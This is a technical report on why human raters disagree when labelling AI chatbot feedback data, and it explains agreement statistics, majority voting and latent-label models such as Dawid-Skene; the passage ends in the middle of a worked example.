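# Expert consensus methods and rater disagreement in AI feedback data

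## How feedback data is made and why raters disagree

Developers of AI chatbots use human judgments to train models to give better answers and to test how good those answers are. A rater, the person who supplies these judgments, may choose between two responses, score a single response on a scale, or mark it as safe or unsafe. These judgments are called feedback data, and the records of which response a rater judged better are called preference data. Raters often disagree, and developers usually resolve the conflict by majority vote, using the answer most raters gave as the label for training. Medicine and forecasting have another tradition for questions on which competent people differ. Members of a panel judge alone, learn what the others think and why, and then judge again under rules fixed in advance. Whether such a procedure would improve feedback data depends on why the raters disagreed.

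### From one comparison to a changed model

The best-known method of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank some responses. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same responses. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot's parameters to favour responses that score well. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, replaces the last two steps by training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it starts from the same human choices. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people can say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write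 the better one.

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four raters. One of its prompts is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The raters split between a 356-word response that went through a list of factors and a 53-word response that left the choice to personal taste.

Datasets differ in how they handle disagreement between raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, three to five people judged each pair, and the developers kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. Suppose five raters had scored the necklace pair −2, −1, +1, +1 and +2, with positive numbers favouring the short answer. The three closest scores are +1, +1 and +2, which average 1.33, so the stored label is +1, meaning the short answer is slightly better. The label doesn't reflect the two raters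 who preferred the long answer. If the three closest scores were more than two points apart, the developers removed the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something. A similar rule removed about 10% of the samples from *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series. Many datasets never show disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either used a single rater or published one combined label.

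Most developers then discard the size of the preference as well and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. The reward model learns from these through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 9 and 8. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

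If three of four raters choose A and the developer keeps all four votes, the formula's best fit for that pair is a 75% probability of choosing A, or a score gap of about 1.1 points. If the developer keeps only the winner, the data contain one choice for A and none for B, and the fit for that pair keeps improving as the gap widens, limited only by the need to score other pairs well. Even when the developer keeps every vote, a probability of 73% fits a crowd in which each person picks A 73% of the time just as well as one in which 73% always pick A and 27% never do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models gave about as large a score gap to contested pairs as to pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. A chatbot that learns from such scores will move towards the short answer for everyone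 who asks about necklaces.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from slips and carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot conversations, for cases in which one person had scored the identical exchange more than once. One rater gave scores of 1 and 47 to a response that merely repeated the user's prompt, apparently because they hadn't read it properly. Another gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. That second rater may have been paying attention, since the reply offered little to have an opinion about and a score was still required. In both cases, the same person gave different scores for no reason they would defend.

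Even careful raters can disagree when they lack context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure. A rater who knows nothing about the user has to imagine one, and two raters will imagine different people.

Raters also disagree because the criteria are unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Safety rules can be unclear too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters each judged for safety. They fitted a simple model to each rater's labels to reveal the rule that person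 seemed to follow. Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request or correcting the user. The experts' reference labels counted such replies as safe, but the policy left open whether changing the subject was good enough.

Raters have different standards when they have read carefully, know the user's situation and understand the rule in the same way, but still disagree about what a good response is. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it, though Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused the difference. A sensible person could defend either view.

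The last two sources of disagreement are hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer clarifies the safety policy by writing that a change of subject counts as safe, this also overrules the raters who see it as tacit acceptance. What looked like unclear wording may turn out to be a disagreement about values that nobody had yet discussed. The sources can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

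### How common each source is

Zhang and colleagues did the most direct work on this question. They selected the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters chose opposite sides, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. That left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, at least one rater on each side had a strong preference. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

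| Cause of the split | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
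| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than rater error. Xu and colleagues read the result as showing that rater error alone explains fewer than a quarter of the contested pairs. The table doesn't fully support that reading. Its last row covers mistakes in the chatbot's response that one rater noticed and another missed or thought unimportant. It has no row for raters who were tired or clicked the wrong button, and could hardly have one, because the researchers inferred causes from the prompts and responses. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length will look like the cause of the disagreement whether or not it was. The three researchers who classified the causes also disagreed with each other fairly often (their agreement, corrected for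 chance, was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

The ten categories don't match the four sources one to one either. The first row roughly corresponds to missing context, but length could belong to almost any source. Two raters may really disagree about how long an answer should be, they may picture different users, or the instructions may not have specified whether brevity counts.

Detecting a rater's slips requires asking the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people rejudged 75 response pairs after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The remaining cases were not necessarily all reversals, since raters could also choose "about the same", and the group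 was small. Even so, a good part of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 response pairs from a dataset of the AI company Anthropic, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student judged the same material in two formats, by choosing between the responses and by scoring each response alone from 1 to 5. When choosing, the two students gave the same answer (A, B or neither) for 59% of the pairs and sharply opposed answers for 13%. When scoring, they gave sharply opposed scores for 9.8% of the items.

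Raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of contested items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A student's choice matched the preference implied by that student's own separate scores just 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' choices matched each other. Correcting for chance widens the difference somewhat, to 0.50 against 0.40. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task and on who does the rating than on the items. Their instructions were deliberately vague and did not define "quality", so the study probably overstates the disagreement that a developer with a detailed rulebook would see. Because each item had only two raters, the researchers also could not distinguish mistakes from differences in standards.

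So there is no reliable breakdown of disagreement by source. Raters probably make more slips and unstable choices than the ten-category table suggests, but their differences over style and refusals are too frequent and too understandable to be explained by carelessness.

### What each source responds to

Adding raters works well against slips if the slips are independent. Suppose all raters share the same view of a pair, but each marks the wrong answer one time in five. A rater who judged the pair twice would then give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is also the figure from the three-day test. A majority of three such raters would match the shared view about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%.

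In practice, raters' slips sometimes lean in one direction, and hiring more raters from the same pool does not cancel them out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Shared misunderstandings do not cancel out either. For example, some DICES raters judged the whole conversation when their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.

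Raters sometimes disagree because a question lacks context that information about the user can supply. Malaviya and colleagues sorted 3,580 questions from five collections used to test chatbots and found that 76% were open-ended and 18% lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?" They then gave raters invented details about the user and what the user wanted. Agreement with the majority answer, between 66% and 71% without the details, rose by about 3 to 5 points. The largest gain, 8.7 points, came in one comparison where the chatbots also had the details, and it was the only statistically significant gain among the human raters. Most of the disagreement remained after the details were added.

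Clearer rules can make raters agree more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified the same political texts twice, first under a loosely worded rulebook and then under one with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may come from practice, since they had already seen the texts, and the texts were not chatbot responses. Higher agreement also doesn't prove better judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the scoring rules for AI models that act as judges produced no detectable improvement in the models' agreement with human ratings on any of three datasets.

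None of this removes a difference of standards. If 60% of people want the short answer about the necklace and 40% want the long one, asking a thousand raters will measure that split precisely but won't resolve it. A developer can write a rule that answers should be short, but raters who follow it will agree only because they have stopped reporting their own views. Whether that is acceptable depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the developer's judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact or about what a community believes, and raters with authority to decide on the public's behalf. A developer can reasonably treat dissent as noise in the first role, but when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of the finding.

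A majority vote treats all four sources of disagreement alike, and latent-label models largely do too. These statistical models assume that each item has a hidden true label and estimate it together with each rater's reliability. In a structured panel, by contrast, members learn something about one another's judgments before they settle on their own. In a Delphi process, they rate anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. In the nominal group technique, they meet, share and clarify their ideas, and vote in private. Either exchange might alert a rater to a mistake they had overlooked, or show two raters that they had pictured different users. It could also pressure someone with a defensible minority view to conform. For which of the four sources does a structured panel improve on counting votes or estimating a hidden label by enough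 to justify its cost?

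## How agreement is measured and what the numbers miss

To compare a panel with a vote, researchers need to measure how much raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of matching pairs of raters, averaged over the items. But raters who pay no attention also sometimes match by chance. Two people who mark 100 chatbot replies safe or unsafe by flipping coins will agree on about 50 of them.

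### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa allows for these accidental matches. It applies to two raters who sort items into categories with no particular order, and it expresses how far they exceeded chance as a share of the most they could have exceeded it by:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In symbols, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

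Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters label 100 replies and agree on 90, calling 45 safe and 45 unsafe. If the ten disagreements split evenly, each rater has called 50 replies safe and 50 unsafe. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "safe" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both "unsafe" another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

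Now suppose that most of the replies are harmless. The raters again agree on 90 of 100, but this time they call 85 of those safe and 5 unsafe. Each rater calls 90 replies safe in total, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

When one answer is rare, kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always agree. This is called the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. An extreme case appears in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, where eight raters checked medical records against a list. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027. On five others they agreed every time, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero when everyone always gives the same answer.

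Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters called unsafe. This value is highest, at 0.50, when the two labels are equally common, and it shrinks as one of them becomes rare. For the mostly harmless replies, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88, twice the kappa for the same labels.

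The gap is just as wide in real data. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 people with relevant degrees to grade search results. One yes-or-no question was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need, and only 11.8% of the answers were "yes". On these answers, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Raw agreement calculated from either figure is about 88%.

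The choice of coefficient depends on whether the question is about the raters or the labels. Two raters who each get 5.3% of replies wrong, independently of one another, would produce both of the worked results above: a kappa of 0.80 where half the replies are actually unsafe, and 0.44 where about 5% are. The raters are equally careful in both cases, so the lower kappa is not evidence against them, but the labels are worse. When unsafe replies are that rare, half of each rater's "unsafe" marks fall on safe replies, and training on those marks will mislead the model about the very cases that matter. An AC1 of 0.88 does not reveal this problem. It helps to publish the raw agreement, the share of each label, and the agreement on the rare label alone. In the 0.44 example, 15 replies were marked unsafe by at least one rater, but only 5 by both.

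### Ordered labels, scores and larger groups

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which makes little sense on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa, also for two raters, gives larger disagreements more weight. It is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted disagreement observed to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. A 1 against a 5 counts four times as much as a 4 against a 5 under linear weights, and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights.

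Weighted kappa requires answers that have a real order. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts whether an AI assistant had stayed within its intended scope, with the answers "below target", "on target" and "above target". Doing too little and doing too much are opposite failures, so these answers don't run from worse to better, and the researchers acknowledge that weighted kappa doesn't strictly suit them.

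Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to more than two raters. It compares the share of rater pairs that agree with the share expected if everyone drew labels at random from the group's combined answers. Because it treats raters as interchangeable, different people can judge different items, as often happens with hired raters.

Krippendorff's alpha covers the most kinds of data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

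alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

or α = 1 − D_o / D_e. The user chooses what counts as disagreement. For unordered labels, each pair of answers either matches or doesn't. For scores, disagreement is the squared difference, so that a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha as the standard measure because it accepts any number of raters, any type of scale and missing ratings. It does not escape the prevalence problem, though. In the two worked examples alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

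The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

In symbols, ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error). If one rater scores every reply ten points lower than the others, σ²_raters grows and the ICC falls. Researchers who care only about the order of the replies can use a version without σ²_raters, so a published ICC means little unless the researchers state which version they used.

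The ICC has a problem similar to the prevalence problem. If raters differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the replies' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 5, the ICC is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20. As chatbots improve and the replies in a comparison become more alike, coefficients can fall even though raters are as careful as before.

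| Measure | Data it suits | Raters | 45 safe, 45 unsafe | 85 safe, 5 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any labels | Two, or more by pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered labels | Two | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels | Two or more | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ranks or scores, with gaps | Two or more | 0.80 | 0.45 |
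| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels, one of them rare | Two or more | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | not meant for labels | not meant for labels |

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can also hide large differences in agreement between the qualities being rated. Granqvist and colleagues' experts scored 30 of the assistant's outputs on four qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and scope, averaging about 0.3 across the four. When the researchers pooled the four sets of scores, kappa was 0.54. Pooling raises the figure because the experts all tend to score the same qualities higher, and the formula counts this as agreement. Kappa was low for scope mostly because the experts read the rubric differently. One expert marked a single output "below target", while another marked 13.

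### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly compare their agreement coefficient with a cut-off, often 0.40, 0.67 or 0.80. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known bands for interpreting kappa. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guide.

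The stricter pair, 0.67 and 0.80, comes from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff noticed that when coders' reliability was below about 0.80, correlations calculated from their codes tended to be statistically insignificant. Values between 0.67 and 0.80 could support tentative conclusions. The rule is sensible for researchers looking for correlations, but it has little bearing on how good labels must be to train a reward model. For that purpose, the pattern of disagreement matters at least as much as the amount. Random errors mostly add noise to the training data, but if raters share a preference for long answers, the language model will learn to write long answers even when the agreement coefficient is high.

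There are at least two sets of bands for the ICC. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, most researchers follow one in which values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.75 are excellent. In the other, values below 0.50 are poor and values above 0.90 are excellent. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" on the first set and "poor" on the second, while a kappa of 0.45 is "moderate". AC1 has no accepted bands. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, it is inappropriate to apply the Landis and Koch bands to AC1, because AC1 and kappa aren't comparable. Doing so can make agreement look stronger. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same psychiatric interviews gave a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on those bands, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial".

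Samples are often too small to distinguish between adjacent kappa labels, such as "fair" and "moderate". Schmidt and colleagues asked raters which of two lists of search results they preferred, and found a kappa of 0.421, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.335 to 0.505. That interval includes values from both the "fair" and "moderate" ranges.

Researchers can also use a cut-off to decide when to stop revising their guidelines. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026), three raters marked which of eight features appeared in students' writing. After 100 texts, they discussed every disagreement, rewrote the guidelines and marked another 100. Alpha for the hardest feature, whether the student had considered someone else's perspective, rose from 0.33 to 0.68. This large improvement is probably real, since a later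 check on texts the raters had labelled independently gave 0.76. But the 0.68 that allowed the work to proceed was only 0.01 above the cut-off, and a different 100 texts could easily have put it below.

### Higher agreement without better judgments

A developer can raise rater agreement to a cut-off by dropping the items the raters disagreed on, even though no judgment has improved. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 replies, with labels evenly split between safe and unsafe, kappa is 0.60. If the developer discards half of the 20 disputed replies as too subjective, the raters agree on 80 of the remaining 90 and kappa rises to 0.78. Discarding all 20 raises it to 1.00. Kappa then measures agreement on an easier set of replies than the raters originally saw or the chatbot will have to produce.

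Selecting among raters' scores also raises measured agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three closest scores from as many as five raters. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three answers will always match, so the retained answers would show perfect agreement even though nobody had read the question. The effect is weaker on a scale with more than two values, but it still raises agreement. To avoid this inflation, researchers have to calculate the coefficient from all the ratings, before removing any items or scores.

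Counting only the cases where raters agree can also make a finding look stronger. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, two of the researchers compared documents that an AI model had selected for a search with those that an existing benchmark marked as relevant, without knowing which were which. Leaving ties aside, they preferred the AI's selection in 77.9% of their judgments. In the 134 cases where both chose the same set, the figure was 89.6%. Schmidt and colleagues report both figures, but the higher one is not stronger evidence, because two people who each favoured the AI's selection 77.9% of the time, regardless of the case, would favour it in about 93% of the cases where they happened to agree.

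Averaging several raters' scores also produces a higher coefficient, and here the gain is real, though narrower than it looks. If a single rater's reliability is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k such raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability of r = 0.27, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.81 / 1.54, or about 0.53, and the average of eleven 2.97 / 3.70, or 0.80. Averaging cancels out part of the raters' individual errors but keeps whatever they have in common. Schmidt and colleagues' search results fit the formula well. The ICC was 0.57 for a single grade and 0.80 for the average of a panel, and the formula predicts 0.80 for three raters.

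Both figures are correct, but the lower one applies to a developer who buys one judgment per item, and the higher one to a developer who will always average three. A reader who sees only the higher figure may think the individual raters agreed well. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, the average score for a dog's "control" had a reliability of 0.75, above the researchers' threshold of 0.7. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.17, and the scores of one pair of raters had a correlation of −0.66, so the dogs one of them rated highly tended to get low marks from the other.

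### Repeatable is not the same as right

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgments of the same items agree, and validity is how well a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. A reliability of 0.80 for the average of eleven raters means that another eleven from the same pool would produce similar averages. If everyone in the pool is impressed by long answers, both groups will give long answers high scores.

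Suppose that 27% of the variation in each rater's scores is common to all raters and the rest is individual error. Suppose also that half of the common variation reflects answer quality and half reflects a preference for longer answers, and that length and quality are unrelated. The average score from eleven raters then has a reliability of 0.80, and with enough raters the reliability approaches 1. However, the correlation between the eleven-rater average and true quality is 0.63, and it can never exceed 0.71 (the square root of one half) however many raters are added, because averaging reduces individual error but not the shared bias toward length.

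Averaging can also hide differences in standards. With the 60/40 split over the necklace answers, a large panel's average score is very reliable, but it may fall in the middle, where hardly any rater's own view lies. The single-rater coefficient would at least have shown that people disagreed.

AI judges show the contrast between consistency and correctness most clearly, since they can be extremely repeatable. Schmidt and colleagues had a model rank the same documents for six language versions of each question, and the rankings correlated at 0.96 on average. They point out that this doesn't make the rankings correct, because a model can misread a question the same way in every language. To test validity, they needed a check from outside the model, so they used the human grades.

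### The same rater, asked twice

A low coefficient between raters can mean that they hold different views or that each of them is unsure. To check which, Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions among the 35 that each expert saw. The experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59. Five repeated questions are too few for a precise comparison, but the experts seem to have agreed with themselves only somewhat better than with one another.

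*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the 2026 study that reported the inconsistent scores for "Hello", looked for the same problem in two public datasets not designed to measure it. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person had scored both. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs, including 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical.

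The researchers read the 44 cases and concluded that in 25 the rater had no real preference to report. In another 14, the rater seemed to have weighed competing considerations differently each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is.

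The finding about harm ratings comes from a different dataset and a less direct method. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used AI models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's scores

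A ratio near 1 means a person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and called the half with lower ratios more consistent. That half gave harm scores about 13 points higher. To see whether the difference affected labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff between harmful and harmless.

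The study's own counts suggest a smaller effect than the published figure of 18.6%. Compared with the full group, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). Only the sum of the two, 28 prompts, comes close to 18.6%. The counts also don't include a comparison with a random half of the raters removed, which would change some verdicts too because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The 13-point gap is between the two halves, so removing the more lenient half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

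More seriously, the ratio can count varied scores within a theme as inconsistency, even when the prompts deserve different scores. Li and colleagues generated their prompts at eleven levels of intended harm. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request that encourages it may count as inconsistent, while one who gives 80 to anything that mentions self-injury will count as consistent. The ratio partly measures how strongly people react to a topic, which may also help explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

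Li and colleagues attribute disagreement in the same data to differences in values. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But such traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. If the lenient raters were applying a different standard, filtering them out would make the remaining labels look more consistent by removing a point of view.

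Better evidence of inconsistency comes from three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people could reasonably see small differences between them, but those would hardly justify a 100-point gap. So some raters respond to wording when they should respond to substance. We don't know how many majority labels are wrong as a result, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

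Developers could measure inconsistency directly at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Judging one person's consistency would take at least 15 to 20 repeats. Screening raters in advance is unlikely to replace repeats, since age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined barely predicted who would have a high ratio. Repeats won't catch a rater who has misunderstood a criterion such as "helpful", because that rater will give the same wrong answer each time.

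## Majority vote and models that infer a hidden true label

Majority vote weights all raters equally, while latent-label models give more weight to the raters they estimate to be reliable. Both work well when each item has one correct label and raters make mistakes independently.

### When counting votes works

The mathematical case for majority vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Condorcet's jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one correct. If each voter is right more than half the time, and voters err independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

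With three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Three raters who are each right 70% of the time therefore produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time (34.3% when all three are right plus 44.1% when exactly two are). Five such raters reach 83.7% and eleven reach 92.2%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, though, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

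### Errors that raters share

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that on three quarters of response pairs, each rater is right 80% of the time. On the remaining quarter, the worse response is longer and looks more thorough, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right on 76.0% of pairs, instead of the 78.4% expected if their errors were independent. Eleven raters reach about 80% instead of 92%. Adding more raters then lowers accuracy towards 75%, because a very large group gets nearly every misleading pair wrong.

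*Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which voters are wrong more often than right. If shared influences never push voters below 50% accuracy on any item, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

Researchers often express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent voters:

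effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

Shared errors are easiest to measure in AI judges, because every judge can label every item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The same problem appears in preference data, where *Agreement Overstates Evidence*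 (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

People seem to do better, as Kohli estimated that ten human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The estimate is rough because it uses labels drawn at random from the 100 collected for each item, so it reflects items that mislead or divide people in general but not particular raters who think alike. It also counts every departure from the majority as an error, even where a sentence reasonably supports two readings.

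### The Dawid-Skene model

A second weakness of majority vote is that it counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a remedy for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model estimates each observer's error rates from the labels alone, and most later models that infer a hidden true label build on it.

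The input is a list of which rater gave which label to which item. From this the model estimates how common each true label is and a confusion matrix for each rater. The matrix shows how often that person gives each answer when a given label is the true one. A lenient safety rater might have this one:

| True label | Rater says "safe" | Rater says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 40% | 60% |

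This rater's "unsafe" label is strong evidence, because unsafe replies are twelve times as likely as safe ones to receive it. Their "safe" label is weaker evidence, because safe replies are only 2.4 times as likely as unsafe ones to receive it. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

The calculation usually starts from the vote shares, so an item on which two of three raters said "unsafe" begins with a probability of 0.67 of being unsafe. It then alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds the confusion matrices fixed and updates the probability of each true label t for each item:

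P(t) ∝ (how common t is) × (product, over the item's raters, of the chance that each would give the answer they gave if t were true)

The maximization step holds those probabilities fixed and updates the matrices. For a true label t and an answer k, a rater's new entry is

(sum of P(t) over the items the rater labelled k) / (sum of P(t) over all the items the rater labelled)

The same step sets the estimated frequency of t to the average of P(t) over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. It produces a probability for every possible label of every item and a confusion matrix for every rater. A developer who wants a single label for an item takes the most probable one.

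Suppose three raters answer whether a reply is unsafe. One who is 90% accurate says yes, and two who are 60% accurate say no. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the expectation step gives

yes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

no: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

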